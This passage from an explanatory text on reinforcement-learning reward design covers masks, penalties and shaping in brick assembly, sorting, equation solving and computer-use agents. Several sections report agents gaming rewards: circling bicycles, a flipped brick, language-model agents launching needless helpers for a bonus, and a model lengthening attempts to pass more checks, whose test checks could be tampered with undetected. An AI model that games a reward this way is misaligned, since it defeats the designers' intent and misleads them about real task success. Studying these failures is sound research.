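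The gap between 0% and 100% reflects the effects of the mask as well as the reward. The mask reduces the number of moves the agent can choose from and also changes the feedback. Without it, a construction ended at the first collision, missing brick, impossible insertion or collapse, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn from later bricks. The mask let the agent keep building and receive a reward for each brick. The agents with masks also kept them during testing, while the agent with penalties was tested without one.

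The penalty in this experiment was also extreme. If any violation carries an infinite penalty, a construction that fails at the twentieth brick scores no better than one that fails at the first. Huang and Ontañón's results on the smallest map suggest that a mild penalty can work when legal moves are easy to find. Liu and colleagues' agent had far more moves to choose from, so a mild penalty might have failed too, but their comparison does not include one.

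The shapes somewhat favoured the full mask. Liu and colleagues chose shapes that had a feasible solution and used the mask itself to generate more than half of them. Even a perfect agent with this mask would fail on a shape that no legal sequence can produce.

### When a rule removes a useful brick

The collision and inventory rules exclude only what a builder physically cannot do, but the task rule also excludes bricks outside the target, which a builder could place. In the earlier two-route example, the task rule would remove both bridging bricks, whatever reward they led to. It would also remove the half-correct brick on the short route, leaving the agent with nothing to place after its first brick.

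A penalty would suit this rule better. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 for each of two bridging bricks and gains 0.25 for each of three correct bricks, which each fill a quarter of the target. Without discounting, it earns 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, so it has a reason to build the bridge but not to scatter bricks around the target.

The stability rule can also be too strict because it requires the structure to stand after every brick. Two blocks that balance each other may be stable together even though neither can stay up alone. Liu and colleagues show that the mask can also check two blocks placed at the same time, but this squares the number of candidate actions, so a million single placements would become a trillion pairs.

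Chen and Liu take a more flexible approach in AssemblyComplete. Their library model is only a guide, so they let the agent place bricks up to a fixed distance outside it. But their similarity filter requires each brick to satisfy

similarity before + β < similarity after.

Chen and Liu describe this as a rule that a brick must not make the similarity worse. The formula is stricter than that unless β is negative. Even at β = 0, it removes a brick that leaves the similarity unchanged. If β is 0.01 and the similarity is 0.70, it removes a brick that raises the similarity to 0.705. A negative β would allow small temporary losses, and therefore some bridges. They call β a tolerance threshold but do not give its value.

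Chen and Liu's reward is a weighted sum, c × the number of target cells filled + d × the similarity. As written, the formula uses the current values of both terms at every step, rather than their change since the previous step. Suppose the building fills 100 target cells and has a gap of four. Filling the gap with one brick gives 104c from the first term, while filling it with four single-stud bricks gives (101 + 102 + 103 + 104)c = 410c for the same shape. The limited stock and the similarity rule restrict this incentive to use smaller bricks but do not remove it. The incentive follows from the formula, but Chen and Liu do not report whether their agent behaved this way.

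### The cost of checking every move

A mask has to test every candidate placement, and some tests are slow. In Liu and colleagues' example, the mask took 60% to 70% of the training time. Chen and Liu tried a similar stability test and found that it quickly became impractical:

| Library model | Bricks in the library model | Time with the stability test | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chair | 17 | 158 seconds | 12 seconds |
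| Temple | 54 | 772 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Bench | 184 | Timed out | 353 seconds |
| Large chair | 587 | Not completed | 3,413 seconds |

The test did not change the final similarity for the two smaller models, so Chen and Liu left it out and required only that each new brick attach to a brick above or below it. This rule prevents floating bricks but does not measure forces, much like the shortcut that Liu and colleagues tested. The finished bench was stable, but the large chair was not.

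The collision test can be very fast. Ahn and colleagues slide a brick-shaped window over the whole grid and count the occupied cells inside it. The brick fits wherever the count is zero. A graphics processor can check all positions at once, which takes 0.0021 seconds for a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, compared with 4.7 seconds without parallel processing.

Ahn and colleagues' system learns without rewards, so its results show that a mask can help without changing a reward. When they switched off the collision test in the chair-completion task, the share of valid results fell from 100% to 0%. The IoU also fell, from 0.534 to 0.441, even though the system placed 142 bricks on average instead of 97. They attribute the lower IoU to the training examples, which contained only legal constructions, so once the system breaks a rule, it has to continue from a kind of building it has never seen. Their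 test does not cover stability.

Sometimes even one check takes a lot of computation. In civil engineering, for example, a program may need long simulations to find out whether a single design change is acceptable. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) studies agents that learn the mask as they go. It argues against penalties because the legality of an action is certain, while rewards may be noisy. A penalty combines the two in one number, so the agent may repeat a violation it could already have ruled out.

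The method keeps every version of the rules that fits the results so far and never tries an action that all these versions forbid. It assumes that an action is legal when a weighted sum of known features is positive, and that each attempt reveals the exact sum. With three features, three independent attempts are enough to calculate the weights, so the agent makes at most three mistakes. The theory is a poor match for structural stability, which is unlikely to depend on such a simple sum.

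Reboul and colleagues also point out that the timing of a test matters because an illegal action ends the episode. If the agent can learn the same fact from a test at the first step or at the last, the later test is better because it risks only the last reward. An agent that always follows the plan with the highest possible return may still keep testing at the start.

### Learning the rules from a weighted sum

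Xu and colleagues use no mask when their language model builds. The model reads the target cells and writes the whole list of bricks in one pass, so it has to learn the rules during training. It first imitates 42,604 existing structures in a space of 20 × 20 × 20 cells. In the reinforcement learning stage, it writes eight buildings for each target, and each finished building earns the reward

R = max(−10, −2N) + 5 × IoU + 3 × I + 2 × C.

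N is the number of overlapping cells. I is the interlocking score and C is the connectivity ratio, both described earlier. They lie between 0 and 1 and count only if the building has no overlaps and stays within the allowed space. The total lies between −10 and 10.

Suppose a building has an IoU of 0.9, an interlocking score of 0.7 and a connectivity ratio of 1. Without overlaps, its reward is 4.5 + 2.1 + 2 = 8.6. One overlapping cell removes both structural rewards and adds a penalty of 2, which leaves 2.5. The first overlap lowers the reward by 6.1, and each further one lowers it by 2 until the penalty reaches its limit at five cells.

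The weights determine which compromises raise the total reward. The model trained without the two structural rewards had an average IoU 0.071 higher than the model trained with all the rewards, which adds about 0.36 points. Under the full reward, it would lose about 3 points for weaker interlocking and connectivity. If the designer cut the two structural weights to a tenth, that loss would shrink to 0.30 points, and the poorly connected buildings would score higher. Xu and colleagues tested removing whole terms but did not test different weights.

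Removing the overlap penalty lowered the share of buildings without overlaps from 99% to 72%. The share had been 0% before reinforcement learning, so the model learned to avoid overlaps in most buildings even without the penalty, probably because it could earn the structural rewards only if a building had no overlaps.

The penalty stops growing at five overlapping cells, which may have mattered in the version without structural rewards. In that version, 96% of buildings had no overlaps, but the average over all buildings was 12.5 overlapping cells, so the faulty 4% must have averaged roughly 300.

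When Xu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and used reinforcement learning alone, the model never produced a readable list of bricks, so the reward gave it nothing to improve on. The agent with penalties in Liu and colleagues' experiment also failed too early to learn from partial success.

Xu and colleagues also compared their model with BrickGPT, which can check its bricks as it builds and go back when the structure becomes unstable. With these checks, BrickGPT avoided all overlaps but took 895 seconds per building, while their model took 58. BrickGPT also matched the target shapes much less closely, with an IoU of 0.349 compared with 0.907. However, its developers designed it to build from written descriptions, so this is not an even comparison of shape matching.

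Xu and colleagues' model does not guarantee that its buildings satisfy every rule. On average, 97% of a building's filled cells belonged to the main connected part, but only 49% of the buildings were fully connected. A loose piece that makes up 1% of a building lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, so the model has little incentive to connect it. The buildings that counted as valid received a perfect stability score in a simulator. The reward does not account for friction, bending or outside forces, and it does not limit the stock of bricks.

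## When the added reward is exploited or traps the learner

A reward added to speed up learning can do harm in two ways. The agent may *exploit* it, collecting the added reward without doing the task. Or the reward may *trap* the agent, which does the task and learns it faster at first, but then settles on a mediocre solution. During training, an agent that exploits the reward has a rising return while its success rate stalls or falls. When an agent is trapped, both level off, and the designer may notice the problem only if an agent trained another way does better.

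### A bicycle and a toy brick

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every metre closer it cycles to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. If the agent instead rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer in one half of each lap and earns about 60 points, so after 17 laps it has earned more than it would for arriving. This reward is not potential-based. A potential-based reward would subtract those 60 points in the second half of each lap.

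Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. One version of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's bottom face, which is high when the brick is stacked. The arm flipped the brick over instead, which also raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking.

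This reward depended on the brick's position rather than on changes in it, so the agent could keep collecting it while the brick lay upside down. Suppose the flip raises the bottom face by 3 centimetres, each centimetre earns 1 point per step, and 100 steps remain. The agent then earns 300 points. If it earned points only for changes in height, it would get 3 points for the flip and keep them. With a potential-based hint, it would also get 3 points, but it would lose them at the end, when the potential returns to zero. The agent might still try the flip early in training, but it would gain nothing overall.

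### A bonus for every helper

Language-model agents can exploit an added reward in much the same way. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can launch copies of themselves to work on parts of a task. In one set of tasks, the agent starts with some materials and has to craft a target item, which may require crafting several other items first. It can give any of these jobs to a copy, which can launch copies of its own.

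A model that rarely delegates gets little chance to learn when delegation is useful, so the researchers considered a bonus for it. An agent receives 1 for completing its own task, plus 0.4 times the share of its helpers that succeed. They compared this with a bonus of 0.4 for every successful helper. The formulas give these rewards:

| What the agent does | Bonus per successful helper | Bonus for the success rate |
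|---|---|---|
| Completes the task alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Completes the task with one successful helper | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Completes the task with five successful helpers | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Fails the task with five successful helpers | 2.0 | 0.4 |

With a bonus per helper, an agent that fails its task after launching five helpers on trivial jobs earns twice as much as one that completes the task alone. During 50 training updates, the agents launched more and more helpers on easy, unnecessary jobs, and each update took longer. Their success rate dropped sharply after update 40. Training remained stable when the bonus was based on the success rate instead.

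The success-rate bonus limits the incentive to delegate but does not remove it. An agent that can complete a task alone still earns 0.4 more if it gives one trivial job to a helper, and it loses part of the bonus if it delegates a hard job that fails. The other version ran for 40 updates before its success rate collapsed, so a run of 50 updates is a short test of stability. Gandhi and colleagues left the bonus out of their main crafting experiments, where the untrained model already delegated enough to solve some tasks. The trained agents solved 95% to 96% of the test tasks without it.

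### Paying for steps only when the goal is met

A designer can also make the added reward depend on the final result. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) recommends making the reward conditional on correctness once a model has begun to exploit a reward with several parts. The warning sign is that the training reward rises while test scores fall. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy got worse.

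In its strictest form, such a gate rewards intermediate steps only if the agent achieves the final goal. In the crafting example, an agent that fails would earn 0 however many helpers succeed. But the gate doesn't prevent needless steps in successful attempts. With a bonus per helper, completing the task with five helpers would still earn 3 and completing it alone only 1, so the designer also has to limit the bonus.

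The gate also removes the information that made the intermediate reward useful. An attempt that completes nine of ten necessary steps receives the same reward as one that completes none. Training methods that compare the rewards of several attempts at the same task then often have no differences to learn from. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, all eight attempts in a group receive 0 about 92% of the time, compared with about 6% at a success rate of 30%.

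The gate therefore removes much less of the learning signal late in training than early on. This fits Verma's recommendation to give partial credit while the reward is stuck at zero, and to add a gate on correctness later if the model exploits the partial credit. The overlap rule in Xu and colleagues' brick reward is a milder gate because the rest of that reward still distinguishes between buildings that fail the test.

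### A score that favoured slow sorting

The clearest example of trapping comes from *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, in which Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to sort lists by issuing one instruction at a time, such as swapping two elements, moving a pointer or calling a function. The network receives only comparisons between a few elements, so the same network can sort a list of any length. Each instruction carries a small fixed penalty, and the episode ends when the list is in order, so the agent gets the highest return by sorting with as few instructions as possible.

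Agents learned to sort correctly much faster with an added difference reward, the change in the number of neighbouring pairs in the right order, but they were more likely to get stuck with an inefficient method. None of the models that outperformed quicksort, a standard fast algorithm, had trained with this reward. Those models learned from the plain penalty and from quicksort as a teacher. In every situation they reached, the program looked up what quicksort would do and made that instruction slightly more probable.

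Agents without a teacher needed the added reward to learn at all. The table shows the average number of instructions for lists of different lengths. Its learned programs could use the instructions that quicksort needs and were trained on lists of 30 to 50 elements.

| Program | 20 elements | 50 elements | 1,000 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | 242 | 789 | 27,634 |
| Learned with a teacher | 224 | 728 | 25,635 |
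| Learned without a teacher | 221 | 1,316 | 502,036 |
| Insertion sort | 209 | 1,276 | 501,052 |

All of the programs sorted every test list correctly. The one learned without a teacher did well on short lists, but on 1,000 elements it needed about 20 times as many instructions as the one learned with a teacher. Its instruction count grew almost exactly like that of insertion sort, a simple method that becomes slow on long lists. These are the best models from a search over training settings, so they do not show how often training runs typically got stuck.

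Counting ordered neighbours can hide progress in sorting. In the list 4 5 6 1 2 3, four of the five neighbouring pairs are in order. Quicksort starts by moving small numbers to the left and large ones to the right. Here it can swap 4 with 3, 5 with 2 and 6 with 1, for added rewards of 0, −2 and −1. In the resulting list, 3 2 1 6 5 4, every number is in the correct half, but only one pair is in order. Like the bridging bricks, these swaps are useful steps that together lower the score.

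Without discounting, the added rewards would sum to the same total for every program that sorts the list, so the fastest program would still be the best. But Li and colleagues used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, and their added reward omits the discount factor that potential-based shaping requires. Quicksort takes about 789 instructions to sort a list of 50 elements. A reward at the end of that run is discounted to less than 0.04% of its value at γ = 0.99, and to about 45% at γ = 0.999. A program that puts neighbours in order early can therefore have a higher return than a faster program that does so late.

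The updates were short-sighted in another way, because they counted the actual rewards for only the next 80 to 320 instructions and used an estimate for everything after that. Learning was most stable when this estimate was the same number for every list. An agent trained this way gets no credit for an early loss that leads to a larger gain 400 instructions later. The experiments do not show how much each of these choices contributed to the trap.

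### One good try or many different ones

A student's course project suggests that the value of partial credit can depend on how many tries the user allows. The project trained a language model with half a billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model had to use every number exactly once. The plain reward was 1 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 0 for anything else.

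The shaped reward also gave credit for being close to a solution. A program listed all correct expressions in advance and counted the changes d that separated the model's expression from the nearest one. A wrong expression then earned

0.1 + 0.5 × e^(−d/2).

For the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and the target 98, the expression (35 + 19) − 44 is wrong by one operator and earns about 0.40 in partial credit. In early runs, the model collected partial credit with trivial expressions such as 1 + 1. The student then restricted the credit to expressions that used exactly the given numbers. Most genuine but wrong attempts can still earn partial credit under this rule, whereas they would earn none if credit required reaching the target.

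The model first learned from worked examples, then trained for 100 updates with one of the two rewards. The table gives the share of test puzzles solved in one try and the share solved at least once in 16 tries.

| Training | 3–4 numbers, one try | 3–4 numbers, 16 tries | 5 numbers, one try | 5 numbers, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 32.8% | 75.6% | 0.41% | 4.28% |
| Plain reward | 57.8% | 72.7% | 0.16% | 1.81% |
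| Shaped reward | 54.0% | 77.4% | 0.98% | 5.02% |

On the easier puzzles, the model trained with the plain reward did better on a single try, but the model trained with the shaped reward did better with four or more. The plain-reward model made fewer arithmetic mistakes but explored fewer expressions. Over 16 tries, it solved fewer puzzles than it had before reinforcement learning, so the plain reward had narrowed its search too far. The shaped-reward model produced more varied solutions and more often reached a correct answer after a mistake.

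Each figure comes from a single training run, and these test sets contained only 50 puzzles. On a set of 400 easier puzzles, the difference on one try almost disappeared (28.6% against 28.1%), while the shaped reward kept a lead of 3.75 points over 16 tries. The evidence that shaping improves coverage is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces accuracy.

Although a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, the shaped reward can still favour consistent near misses over occasional correct answers. A model that always misses by one change earns 0.40 on average, while one that is right a quarter of the time and otherwise misses by five changes earns about 0.36. These averages are calculated from the formula, and the project did not test whether the difference affected training.

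### Rewarding simpler equations

In equation solving, an intermediate reward seems to have been much more useful. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, O'Keeffe (2026) trained an agent to solve equations for x by applying one operation at a time, such as subtracting a term from both sides or expanding a bracket. The reward for each step is the drop in the equation's complexity, measured as the total number of nodes and edges in the diagram that represents it. For example, the expression ax + b has five nodes and four edges, so its complexity is 9.

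Some necessary steps make an equation more complex. One of O'Keeffe's agents had to solve

e + (ax + b)/(cx + d) = 0.

The agent first multiplied the left side by cx + d, which raised the complexity of that side from 29 to 41 and earned a reward of −12. It then expanded the product to ax + b + cex + de, which lowered the complexity to 23 and earned +18. Because the second step recovers the loss from the first, even an agent that looks only two steps ahead can learn that the multiplication is worthwhile. In quicksort, the delay between a loss and its recovery can last hundreds of instructions.

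O'Keeffe compared the full system with a version rewarded only for the final outcome, using three random seeds for each. The version without intermediate rewards did substantially worse, and its episodes ran so long that it needed a time limit for every step. But this version also lacked the rule that gave the agent more practice on equations it had rarely solved, so the comparison shows only that the intermediate rewards and the practice rule helped together.

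Agents sometimes failed because they kept repeating an action, so O'Keeffe subtracted 0.1 from the reward whenever the agent chose the same action twice in a row. On a set of equations that included quadratics, cubics and exponentials, the penalty lowered the average share solved over three seeds from 35% to 11%, and all three runs with it finished at the same score. In the full system, removing the penalty raised the average from 49% to 89%. All three seeds improved, although one improved only slightly.

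Rerunning with the same seed changed the result by 8 points on average and by up to 25, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but their direction was the same for every seed. The penalty also does not cover alternation between two actions, which accounted for 12% of failures in one class of equations on a larger problem set. Repetition of a single action accounted for 81%.

Even without the penalty, the intermediate reward did not reliably keep agents from getting stuck. On the larger set, with 10,000 training equations, three of five runs learned to solve a substantial share of new equations, while the other two solved at most 10%. Most of the stuck runs' training successes came from the class of equations that was easiest to learn. The five runs differed only in their random seed, so a single run could have made the reward look either good or useless.

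### Counting the checks a computer task passes

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used partial credit to train a 122-billion-parameter language model to carry out tasks on a Linux computer, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. Each task has automatic checks that the model can't see. Early in training, the model could not complete many of the tasks, so rewarding only complete success would have given most attempts 0.

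The model receives its reward once, at the end of the attempt: the number of checks passed divided by 20. The divisor is deliberately fixed, rather than set to the number of checks in the task, so that more work earns more credit, assuming each check represents a roughly similar amount of work. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns only 0.1. However, a complete solution to a task with four checks, the median number, earns only 0.2.

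Yang and colleagues tested the trained models on 89 separate tasks:

| Reward | Training tasks | Success before training | Best success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success only | 14,601 from a public collection | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Number of checks passed | 37,484 generated tasks | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Number of checks passed | 15,000 selected tasks | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The results appear to strongly favour partial credit, but the runs differed in more than the reward. The first run started from a weaker model, used tasks without separate results for each check, and had an untrained value network, which predicts returns. It also lacked a technique that keeps the model's calculations consistent between sampling and training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of the reward. The last two runs used the same kind of reward but still differed by about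 4 points, so the choice of tasks may also have mattered.

How well partial credit worked depended on the learning method. Another run used the same reward and the same 15,000 tasks, but with a method that compares several attempts at each task instead of training a value network. The reward fluctuated without a clear trend, and the model solved 51.7% of the test tasks after both 10 and 20 updates. The successful run had already reached 56.2% after 10 updates.

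A model may also exploit the reward by prolonging an attempt just to pass a few more checks. In earlier experiments with a smaller model, the number of turns grew out of control, and a penalty on length did not stop it. In the main run, the average number of turns per training attempt doubled from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. To make cheating harder, the researchers rejected tasks whose checks were too weak, revealed the answer or allowed shortcuts. The checks still run on the computer that the model controls, and nothing detects whether the model has tampered with them.

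### What distinguishes the successes

Partial credit was most useful where complete successes were rare. Before reinforcement learning, the Countdown model solved a third of the easier puzzles on its first try, so the plain reward had enough successes to reinforce. It solved 0.4% of the puzzles with five numbers, and only the shaped reward improved on that. Yang and colleagues counted checks for the same reason. The sorting programs did not need partial credit once they had a teacher to guide them, and the teacher did not score any lists.

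It also matters whether the partial score measures part of the task itself. Passing a check is part of what the user wants from a repaired program, whereas the number of helpers or the height of a brick's bottom face only indicates progress. Gandhi and colleagues found that helpers learned better when each was rewarded for its own job than when all shared the top agent's reward. After 100 updates, the success rate was 89% with separate rewards and 79% with the shared one. In crafting tasks, a program can verify exactly whether a helper has made the requested item. These separate rewards are as frequent as the bonus per helper, but a helper can earn one only by completing its assigned job.

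An accurate partial score can still trap the agent if losses take too long to recover. The terminal reward of Yang and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends only on the result at the end of the attempt. The complexity reward for equations avoids much of it when a step that lowers the score leads to a gain almost immediately. The bin-packing bonus had a different fault, because it changed which finished packings received the highest reward.

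Li and colleagues also trained a network on the knapsack problem, where an intermediate reward worked even without a teacher. The agent could add and remove items, and it received a best-so-far reward, so it lost no reward when it removed an item to try another.

The agent trained on problems with 4 to 8 items. On problems with up to 640 items, it found selections about as good as those of a systematic search that had five times as many steps. It also did better than an agent that learned partly by imitating that search, whereas in sorting the imitating agent did better. In this task, the best-so-far reward matched the goal closely enough that imitation did not help, though the polygon-nesting agents showed that such a reward is not always the better choice.
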